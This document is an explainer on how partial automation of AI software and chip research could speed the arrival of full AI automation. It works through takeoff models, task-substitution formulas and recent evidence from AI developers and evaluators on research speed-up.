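# How partial automation of software and chip research affects the timeline to full AI automation

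## What is partial automation of AI research, and how could it bring full automation closer?

AI research consists of many tasks, such as thinking of a change to a training method, writing the code to try it, running the experiment, and working out why the result looks odd. Under partial automation, AI systems do some of these tasks and people do the rest. Full automation means that AI can do every task in a stated domain. The domain matters a lot, because AI that can do all coding may still choose bad research projects, and AI that can do all AI research may still fail at much of the other cognitive work in the economy. The best-known forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all cognitive work, the widest of these domains.

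AI research improves AI, so AI that takes over part of the research could bring full automation closer. Researchers have used AI for this on a small scale for about a decade. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. At the AI developer Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. People were still closely involved in the other 74%, so the automation was partial.

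### From Good's machine to a share of tasks

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that AI might speed up its own development, with ultraintelligent machines designing all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts from full automation and doesn't cover machines that can do only part of a designer's work.

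Later writers modelled the loop mathematically. Ord traces a little-known line of work by computer scientists, among them Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. The treatment of partial automation came from economics. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied to the production of ideas a model that economists had built for factories and offices, in which machines gradually take over tasks from workers. Its examples of research tasks that had already benefited from automation are typing and distributing papers, getting data from libraries, solving maths problems and sequencing genomes.

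In their main case the tasks are complements, meaning that a project needs all of them and a surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. The tasks that people still do therefore limit overall progress. If machines take over a larger share of tasks once and then stop, research gets a one-time boost, but long-run growth stays the same in the standard case, where ideas get harder to find. If machines instead keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is higher for as long as this continues. Partial automation can therefore matter well before full automation, but how much depends on whether the automated share keeps rising.

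Tom Davidson, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, connected this to AI forecasting in the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). The model builds on the work of Aghion and colleagues and on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Cotra forecast when developers could afford a training run large enough for human-level AI, assuming that algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson made those rates depend on research effort, and let AI systems that fall short of full automation supply some of that effort. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that counting the work of these earlier systems makes the forecast date earlier.

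### What it means for AI to do a task

The meaning of "AI can do 20% of the tasks" depends on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that goes on in the worker's brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. Tasks are the smallest steps of the work, so AI either can or cannot do each one. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020 (hours multiplied by hourly pay). On this definition, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can do the tasks that earned people 20% of all pay for cognitive work. The same scheme applies to AI research, with research work in place of the whole economy. Davidson admits that this percentage is hard to measure in practice, and that a list from 2020 lacks the new tasks the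 economy keeps adding.

Even with a good list, it is easy to run together three different claims about a task.

One is that AI *can do* the task. Davidson requires that AI can do it "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from changing their software and workflows to let AI do it, and could finish the changes within a year if they made this a priority.

Another is that there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the people who do it. If an AI system can do half of all cognitive tasks, but the world's chips can run only one copy, hardly anyone's work changes. Davidson gives the example that if people write a billion emails a day, AI can replace them only when it can write more than a billion of similar quality a day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research using this distinction between what AI can do and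 how much of it can be run. Better AI can widen the share of research tasks that AI is able to do, and it can also raise the amount of research that a given stock of chips supplies. If only the share widens, a fixed stock of chips must cover more and more tasks, and if only the research per chip rises, the tasks that AI cannot do become the limit. For the largest developers, running enough copies may turn out to be easier than making AI capable enough. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

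The remaining claim is that people actually use AI for the task. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define automatability so that a task can be automatable without being automated, since slow adoption or regulation can keep people in the job. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research than elsewhere, because the work does not face customers and attracts less regulation. Still, the Full Takeoff Model includes no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it, and Davidson grants that adding one would delay full automation.

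### Effective compute

A forecast also needs some way to say how far off the remaining tasks are, and for this the models use a quantity called effective compute. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. For the largest training run of a given year,

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on training

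Software efficiency measures how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields, relative to a base year. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, software efficiency has risen tenfold, and each 2025 FLOP counts as ten 2020 FLOP. FLOP per dollar measures hardware price-performance.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

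growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

This holds exactly for continuous growth rates, or for growth measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson gives numbers for the sum in two periods. The left-hand column covers roughly the decade before the forecast. The other column is a guess about the period in which the share of the economy's tasks that AI can automate rises from 20% to 100%.

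| Orders of magnitude per year | Past decade | From 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The figure of 0.4 for algorithms is now at the low end of estimates. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect for leading models range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold a year for all stages together, or 0.4 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year.

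Effective compute is a crude measure. The research group Epoch AI also uses it, in an economic model called *GATE* (2025). Epoch lists as one of the model's limitations that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, although some improvements may help more at one scale of computation than at another. The measure is convenient because these models usually treat a task as automatable once the effective compute of the largest training run is large enough.

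### Three loops

Each of the three factors can grow faster when AI does more of the work, and so each belongs to a feedback loop.

In the software loop, AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research, such as most of the coding. The same staff then gets through more research in a year and finds better algorithms sooner. These algorithms raise software efficiency, so the next training run gets more effective compute out of the same chips, and the resulting model can do more research tasks than the last one. More efficient software may also let the same chips run more copies of the model. The loop needs no new hardware, and Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put the improved system to work on research almost immediately. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more research than the one before.

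In the hardware loop, AI does some of the chip design work. Better designs give more FLOP per dollar, so the same budget buys a bigger training run, which produces a more capable model that can do more of the design work. A weak version of this loop has existed for decades, since engineers use the latest chips to run the tools for designing the next ones. The hardware loop is slower than the software loop because a better design doesn't help until the chips are made, and Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles as typically years long.

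More capable AI also does more paid work, so the companies that sell it earn more and spend part of that income on chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Those chips help make AI more capable, which raises revenue again. Cunningham and colleagues note that this feedback loop can be measured across a whole economy, through GDP, or within a single firm, through its revenue, and they consider the single-firm version clearly under way. The Full Takeoff Model uses GDP. In that model, if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The revenue loop can run even if AI does no research, which makes it harder to determine what partial automation of research contributes.

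### Years saved

Modellers can isolate that contribution by running one model twice. In the first run, AI does research tasks as soon as it can. In the second, the modeller switches research automation off and keeps everything else the same, including the effective compute that full automation requires and the growth of human research effort. Years saved is the gap between the two dates of full automation. If full automation of all cognitive work arrives in 2040 with AI's help and in 2044 without it, partial automation has saved four years. The result depends on which effects of AI the second run removes. Davidson's estimate that earlier AI systems speed things up by about six years, for example, includes their effect on GDP, and through GDP on spending, as well as their effect on research.

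A forecast date alone does not show how much the forecast depends on research automation. Two models may both predict 2040, even though one assumes that full automation needs little more computation than developers already use, and the other assumes that it needs far more but that AI will do much of the research required to get there. Without research automation, the first date would hardly change, while the second might be a decade later. Comparing dates from different models does not isolate the effect of automation either, because the models may differ in other ways. Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work is 2043, compared with 2053 for human-level AI in the biological anchors framework when it uses the same distribution over training requirements. But Davidson also allowed for higher spending, and for the chance that running a weaker AI for longer could substitute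 for a larger training run.

The effect of AI is best measured by comparing future progress with what it would have been without AI, rather than with past progress. In Davidson's table, the total rate of progress rises only from 1.0 to 1.3, even though algorithms and hardware both improve twice as fast, because growth in spending slows as budgets and the supply of chips run into limits. With that slowdown and no help from AI, the total would have been 0.8, so AI makes progress about 60% faster than it would otherwise have been.

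Timing matters as much as size. Suppose that ten years of work at the ordinary pace separate the present from full automation. If AI doubles the pace at once, the work takes five years and AI has saved five. If it doubles the pace only after eight years, the last two years of work take one year, and the saving is one year. A tenfold speed-up that arrives after nine years saves less than eleven months. In general, a speed-up by a factor of *s* that begins when *R* years of ordinary work remain saves

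*R* × (1 − 1/*s*)

years, which can never exceed *R*, however large *s* becomes. A speed-up of only 1.3 that lasts through all ten years of work saves 2.3 years, more than twice as much as the tenfold speed-up at the end. (Davidson's conservative guess for AI that has automated a fifth of the cognitive tasks in AI research happens to be a factor of about 1.3.) The sum is generous to AI in one respect, because it speeds up everything, while help with research does nothing directly for the part of progress that comes from larger budgets.

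Davidson stresses a consequence of this that can seem backwards at first. For a given amount of effective compute needed for full automation, full automation comes sooner when the transition from 20% to 100% of tasks takes longer. If AI that can do 20% of tasks needs far less effective compute than full automation, this useful but limited AI arrives early and has many years to speed up research. If it needs only slightly less, the transition is abrupt, partial automation saves very little time, and full automation comes later.

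## How much faster does research go when AI does a share of the tasks?

The formula for years saved contains a speed-up, *s*, which has to be calculated for AI systems that do not exist yet. Forecasting models calculate it from the share of research tasks that AI does, *f*, the amount of AI labour available for those tasks, and how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If AI produces a thousand times as much code while people still choose the projects and interpret the results at their old pace, research might become many times faster or hardly faster at all. The three standard formulas give very different answers because they make different assumptions about how far the extra work can make up for the shortage. All three weight each task by the working time (or pay) it took up before AI.

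### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it relates the speed of a whole program to the speed of its parts. Suppose a research project takes one person ten weeks, five of them spent coding. If AI does the coding instantly, the project takes five weeks, and the person can finish twice as many projects in a year. If AI merely codes ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, for a speed-up of 1.8. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people did,

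speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

As *k* grows, the speedup rises towards a limit of 1/(1 − f). This limit is 1.33 when AI does a quarter of the work, 2 when it does half, and 10 when it does 90%.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 forecast from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, relies on this ceiling. In it, Thomas Kwa makes an educated guess that between 25% and 50% of AI research was automated in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. Kwa chose the law because it makes the conservative assumption that extra AI output on one task does not make up for a shortage on another.

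The share in the formula is the share of their working time that people used to spend on the tasks AI now does. AI's share of the output can be much larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, rather than ten times. AI makes code easy to produce, so people generate a lot of code that has very little value.

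### The Cobb-Douglas formula

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first works through a more optimistic formula, of a type that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here *L* is human research labour and *C* is AI research labour, which can be counted in human-researcher equivalents. The input is *L* when *f* is 0 and people do everything, and *C* when *f* is 1.

Davidson's formula comes from multiplying together the inputs to all the tasks, so a tenfold surplus on one task exactly offsets a tenfold shortage on another of equal weight, although zero input on any task still stops research. The speed-up also has no upper limit. If AI can do only a tenth of the tasks but supplies a million times as much labour as the human staff, research goes four times as fast under Davidson's formula, but at most 1.11 times as fast under Amdahl's law. Davidson uses the Cobb-Douglas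 version because its algebra is simple, and warns that it excludes certain bottlenecks. The Full Takeoff Model itself uses a constant-elasticity formula.

### The constant-elasticity formula

This formula covers the ground between the other two:

research input = [f^(1/σ) × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The formula approaches Amdahl's law as σ falls towards 0 and Cobb-Douglas as σ rises towards 1.

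Tadepalli derives this version by assuming that a developer puts its people where they add the most. As long as AI labour is plentiful, they all work on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI labour is so scarce that the tasks AI can do would get less work than the rest, some people work on the AI tasks too, until every task gets the same amount of work. Total input is then *L* + *C*.

For σ below 1, the exponent on *C* is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. Only the human term is left, and the speed-up can never exceed

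(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

This ceiling is the product of two gains. The first, a factor of 1/(1−f), comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. The second, a factor of (1−f)^(−σ/(1−σ)), comes from the surplus of AI work making up for part of the shortage of human work. Amdahl's law includes only the first gain.

### A worked example

Suppose AI does half the tasks and supplies labour worth 100 times that of the human staff. Before automation, each task gets one unit of work. Afterwards, people spend all their time on the other half of the tasks, so each of those gets 2 units. AI labour also goes to only half the tasks, so each of those gets 200. The speed-up is an average of 2 and 200, and the formulas differ in which kind of average they use.

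Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is the smaller number, 2. Under Cobb-Douglas, it is the geometric mean, √(2 × 200) = 20. The constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, gives 5.5, just below its ceiling of 5.9.

Davidson's formula as written gives only 10, the square root of 1 × 100, because it omits a constant that Davidson calls unimportant, 1/(f^f × (1−f)^(1−f)). The constant arises because both kinds of labour concentrate on fewer tasks. It equals 1 when *f* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 2 when *f* is one half, as in this example. Omitting it doesn't affect growth rates at a given *f*, which are what Davidson uses the formula for.

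Much of the gain depends on people reallocating their time. If they kept dividing it as before, each human task would still get one unit, and the constant-elasticity result would be 2.8 instead of 5.5.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, with AI labour still worth 100 times human labour.

| Share of tasks AI does | Amdahl's law | Constant elasticity (σ = 0.61) | Ceiling for σ = 0.61 | Cobb-Douglas |
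|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 367 | 87 |

With σ = 0.61, AI labour is so plentiful when AI does 20% or 50% of the tasks that more of it would speed up research very little. At 90%, the speed-up is still far below its ceiling, and more AI labour would increase it a lot.

These speed-ups are in research labour, and progress itself may speed up less because experiments also need computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about claims for one of Anthropic's models, guesses that labour has to become about five times as fast before AI progress doubles in speed.

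### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth generally use a σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily machines have replaced labour across whole economies. For AI that does half the tasks, that range gives a ceiling of 4 to about 8. The AI Futures Model, a December 2025 forecast of how AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research, has stronger bottlenecks. According to METR, the model's setting for coding tasks corresponds to a σ of one third, which lowers the ceiling to 2.8. None of these values comes from observing AI take over research tasks.

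In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones cites estimates that do come from research, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But these estimates are based on differences between the people in research teams, and machines might combine with people differently.

Jones also argues against weak bottlenecks from experience with computers. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is evidence against weak bottlenecks only if such arithmetic used to be a substantial part of economists' work. If it took up 1% of their time, a ten-millionfold improvement would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.2, even under Cobb-Douglas.

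Jones calculates that, with σ at 0.5 and a fixed research budget of which machines account for a third, making all the machines infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and microscopes, buildings and other equipment do the rest, making AI infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. In Jones's example, people start out doing half of all research tasks, and the target is a tenfold speed-up. However good AI is, it can't reach that target until it takes over about half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, the more tasks it takes over, the less productive machines need to be. If AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive on average as they are at the start, while at 80% they only have to become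 10 times as productive.

### When AI adds more than hiring does

A related question is when AI becomes a bigger source of growth in research input than hiring. Davidson's formula is a product, so growth rates add, as they do for effective compute. At a given *f*,

growth of research input = (1−f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

Davidson guesses that human input to software research will grow by about 25% a year once investors and governments recognise what AI can do. A rough estimate for AI labour is 100% a year, the growth rate of effective compute (both are continuous rates). If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in software research, it contributes *f* × 100% to growth. On these estimates, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25%, as much as hiring does.

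The share is the same for chip research because two differences roughly cancel out. Human input grows more slowly there, at 17% a year, which makes it easier for AI to overtake hiring, but Davidson assigns 30% of the work to physical equipment that AI cannot replace.

Two corrections move the 25% figure in opposite directions. Hiring matters less when people do fewer of the tasks, so its contribution is (1−f) × 25%, which makes the two contributions equal at *f* = 0.2. Bottlenecks raise that value, and Davidson's overall guess is about 0.35.

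Bottlenecks have this effect because they change the weight on AI labour. Under Cobb-Douglas that weight is *f*, however much AI labour there is. With σ below 1, the weight falls as AI labour becomes abundant. In the worked example, AI does half the tasks, but with σ = 0.61 its weight is only 5%. AI labour that grows by 100% a year then adds just five percentage points to the growth of research input. The crossover therefore depends on how much AI labour there already is. With σ = 0.61 and hiring's smaller weight taken into account, it comes at 35% of tasks if AI labour is a little under twice human labour, and at 72% if AI labour is 100 times human labour. (This leaves out the extra growth that comes from automating further tasks.)

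As AI takes over some research tasks, the pace of research depends less on those tasks and more on the ones AI cannot do. Davidson compares this to how education and healthcare, which are hard to automate, have grown as a share of GDP while agriculture has shrunk. In an AI laboratory, once writing code takes almost no time, researchers spend their week choosing experiments and interpreting results, and a delay in that work delays everything else.

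Charles Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model of the US economy, automation makes growth accelerate, but the weak links make that acceleration remarkably slow. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, argues that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this drag. A single speed-up figure for "AI that does half the tasks" is therefore useful only for a short time. It becomes relatively less important if the share stays at half, and is soon out of date if the share keeps rising.

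### The apple-picking model

In all three formulas, AI that does a fixed share of the tasks keeps the pace of research higher for as long as it is in use. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) propose a different model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, starting from the observation that AI agents already find some improvements to AI software on their own but have not replaced the researchers. Such an agent is neither a tool that makes people faster nor a substitute for a person.

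In their model, the improvements still to be found are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, and AI can reach only those below a certain height:

improvements left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

λ is the share of possible improvements within AI's reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds improvements. Spending on people reduces the improvements left to find both within and beyond AI's reach, while spending on AI reduces only those within its reach. A developer that spends only on AI therefore never finds the rest, however much it spends.

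If AI initially finds more improvements per dollar than people do, the cheapest plan is to spend on AI until its returns fall to match people's, then spend the rest on people. Suppose AI can find half of the improvements, finds these ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and people alone would find 63% of all the improvements in a year. The developer should then spend the first 2.6 months of its budget on AI, which would find as many improvements as people would in about seven months. People then take over, and each month they find the same fraction of the remaining improvements as they would have without AI. Even an unlimited number of agents could find no more than people would in 8.3 months, because half of the improvements are beyond AI's reach.

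With a constant speed-up, the time saved grows with the amount of work left. In the apple-picking model, a given AI system saves at most eight months, whether full automation is three years away or ten. Further savings have to come from new AI systems that can do tasks the earlier ones couldn't. If developers release these often enough, the series of jumps may look like a steady acceleration.

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from 2025 and early 2026. In one, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking research.

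In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contestants have reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new optimisation method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions made with AI cut it by about 1% each.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before they stopped making progress. Newer models will get further, so the examples are better evidence that progress levels off than of where it levels off now. The examples are also few, and they come from problems where a computer can score each attempt quickly.

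The model has gaps, several of which its authors acknowledge. It leaves out human discoveries that bring new improvements within AI's reach. It also leaves out the help AI gives people with their own work, which speeds up research in the way the task formulas describe. Tadepalli objects that AI labour is so abundant in the model that the cost of running it hardly matters. AI laboratories use both agents that search on their own for better settings or faster code and assistants that take over parts of a researcher's day. The apple-picking model probably fits the agents, and the task formulas fit the assistants.

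### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

The task formulas require a weighted list of tasks, and nobody outside the AI companies has a good one. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how much of the work in each category AI does, but has published only the totals.

Davidson uses the growing weight of unautomated tasks to represent new tasks that a fixed list misses and that AI cannot do at first. This accounts for essential new work, but not for work that people take on only because AI has made it nearly free, such as a chart or a test that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. Such work can raise AI's share of everything a company does without making research any faster. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the share of work done by AI a fairly useless measure.

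People also have to check what AI produces. If checking takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law falls from 2 to 1.67 when AI does half the work, and from 10 to 3.6 when it does 90%. Checking therefore reduces the speedup most when AI does nearly everything. It is also expensive in some of the most valuable research. Cunningham and Shetty argue that agents may find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the long first stage of training a large model, because it costs a lot to find out whether a change works at full scale. Jones also notes that in many projects one failed step ruins the whole project.

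Judgement about what to try, which researchers often call taste, fits the formulas worst. Choosing the next experiment may take a researcher only an hour a week, so it gets little weight when tasks are weighted by time, but it determines how much researchers learn from all their other hours. If AI picked experiments that taught researchers twice as much, every remaining hour of human work would yield twice as much, and the ceiling of 1/(1−f) on the speedup would not apply. Tadepalli's model treats judgement better than the best people's only as greater efficiency at one task. Kwa's model does not treat judgement as a separate skill, so Kwa warns that progress after AI has automated AI research could be faster than the model predicts. The AI Futures Model does represent taste separately, but this requires estimating about six more parameters.

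## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Published answers to this question run from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of the spread arises because people use "speed-up" for different quantities:

- how often AI succeeds at a single research task
- how much code a person produces
- how much research a person gets done in total
- how fast the resulting models improve

Even when AI speeds up coding a lot, it may speed up research only a little. If a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 4 hours and the week's work takes 28. By Amdahl's law, the researcher then gets about 1.4 times as much done. Progress in AI models speeds up by less than this, because it also depends on computing power for experiments and training.

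### Success on single tasks

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied a lot with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

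An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save less than 46% of the work, because a person still has to brief it and check its results. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, briefing and checking take half an hour, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. At a success rate of 23%, the task still takes the person 2.8 hours on average, so the agent hardly helps. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4, and at 79% it takes 1.1 hours, a speed-up of about 2.7. The same agents can therefore greatly speed up some parts of a researcher's job and do little for others, depending on how often they succeed.

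OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company measures its agents' success. An AI classifier reads the agents' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes. In the six months the report covers, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

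Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and this can bias the figures in either direction. If they keep the work that agents are bad at for themselves, the success rate across all research tasks is lower than 46%. But OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If the tasks became harder in ways that the time estimates miss, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

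Tests with a fixed set of tasks avoid this problem but are less like real research. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave the same seven research engineering problems to AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents used models that are now long out of date, and the problems were smaller than real projects, with clearer goals and faster feedback. METR (2025) also tried an agent on some real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

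Newer models have made such tests less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR evaluation of public models from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Coding output

Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase. This is much more than faster coding alone could produce if each project still needed the same amount of code. If coding used to take 40% of an engineer's time and AI now did it instantly, the engineer would finish 1.67 times as many projects. Eight times as much code would then mean nearly five times as much code per project, unless AI had also greatly sped up the rest of the work.

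Some of that extra code is probably useful, such as a quick version of an idea that would once have taken too much work to try. But a team may try far more ideas without finding good ones any more often, and AI may write longer code for the same job. The eightfold figure shows that AI has changed how engineers work, but it is weak evidence about the pace of research.

OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents measure an input to research. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The November report puts the median at $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. In August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June, their total running time was less than the staff's. An agent's day may be worth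 much less than a person's, since several agents may work on one problem and some will fail.

The September report also has some evidence that relates more directly to research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew over the same period, so more experiments do not necessarily mean that people were more productive. Fewer people came to the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

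OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the results. Agents did more of every activity in August than in January, especially coding, technical help and monitoring. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Because of bottlenecks, OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its activity figures.

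### What one person gets done

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI speeds up a person's work, by comparing similar tasks done with and without it. METR ran one with experienced open-source software developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools they used are now out of date, and they were not doing AI research, but the result still matters for interpreting surveys because the developers believed that AI was making them faster.

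METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with the data. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost some of the people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) nevertheless interprets the new data as a sign that AI had begun to speed developers up, probably by more than the raw numbers show.

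That leaves surveys as the main source on a person's total output. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff have given higher figures, which have risen with each generation of models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, so a few must have given very high answers. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan suspected that these numbers were inflated. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, staff estimated a gain of about 4 times. By November, staff who used unreleased models were informally reporting gains of about 12 times (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

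These answers have obvious weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the coarse and poorly framed questions, and its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

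People asked how much faster AI makes them may also think of the tasks where it helps most, or count work that was only worth doing because AI made it quick. Anthropic's staff are judging their employer's product. The rise from 2 to 12 is better evidence than any single estimate, since a constant bias would cancel out. But the groups and how they were asked changed too, so the rise is hard to take literally.

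### How fast models improve

The timeline to full automation depends most on how fast models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main source on this pace, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have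 risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Different ways of analysing the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

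METR's estimate also depends on its choice of baseline. On the public index, Epoch AI finds that the best models have advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's baseline starts six months before those first reasoning models. If progress was unusually slow during part of the baseline, some of the later acceleration is only a return to a more normal pace. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high.

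According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, and less mathematics. That mix may suit a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, but it is a weaker guide to when AI will automate all cognitive work, since much of that work has no clear right answer. METR is uncertain how well its figures reflect broader real-world ability.

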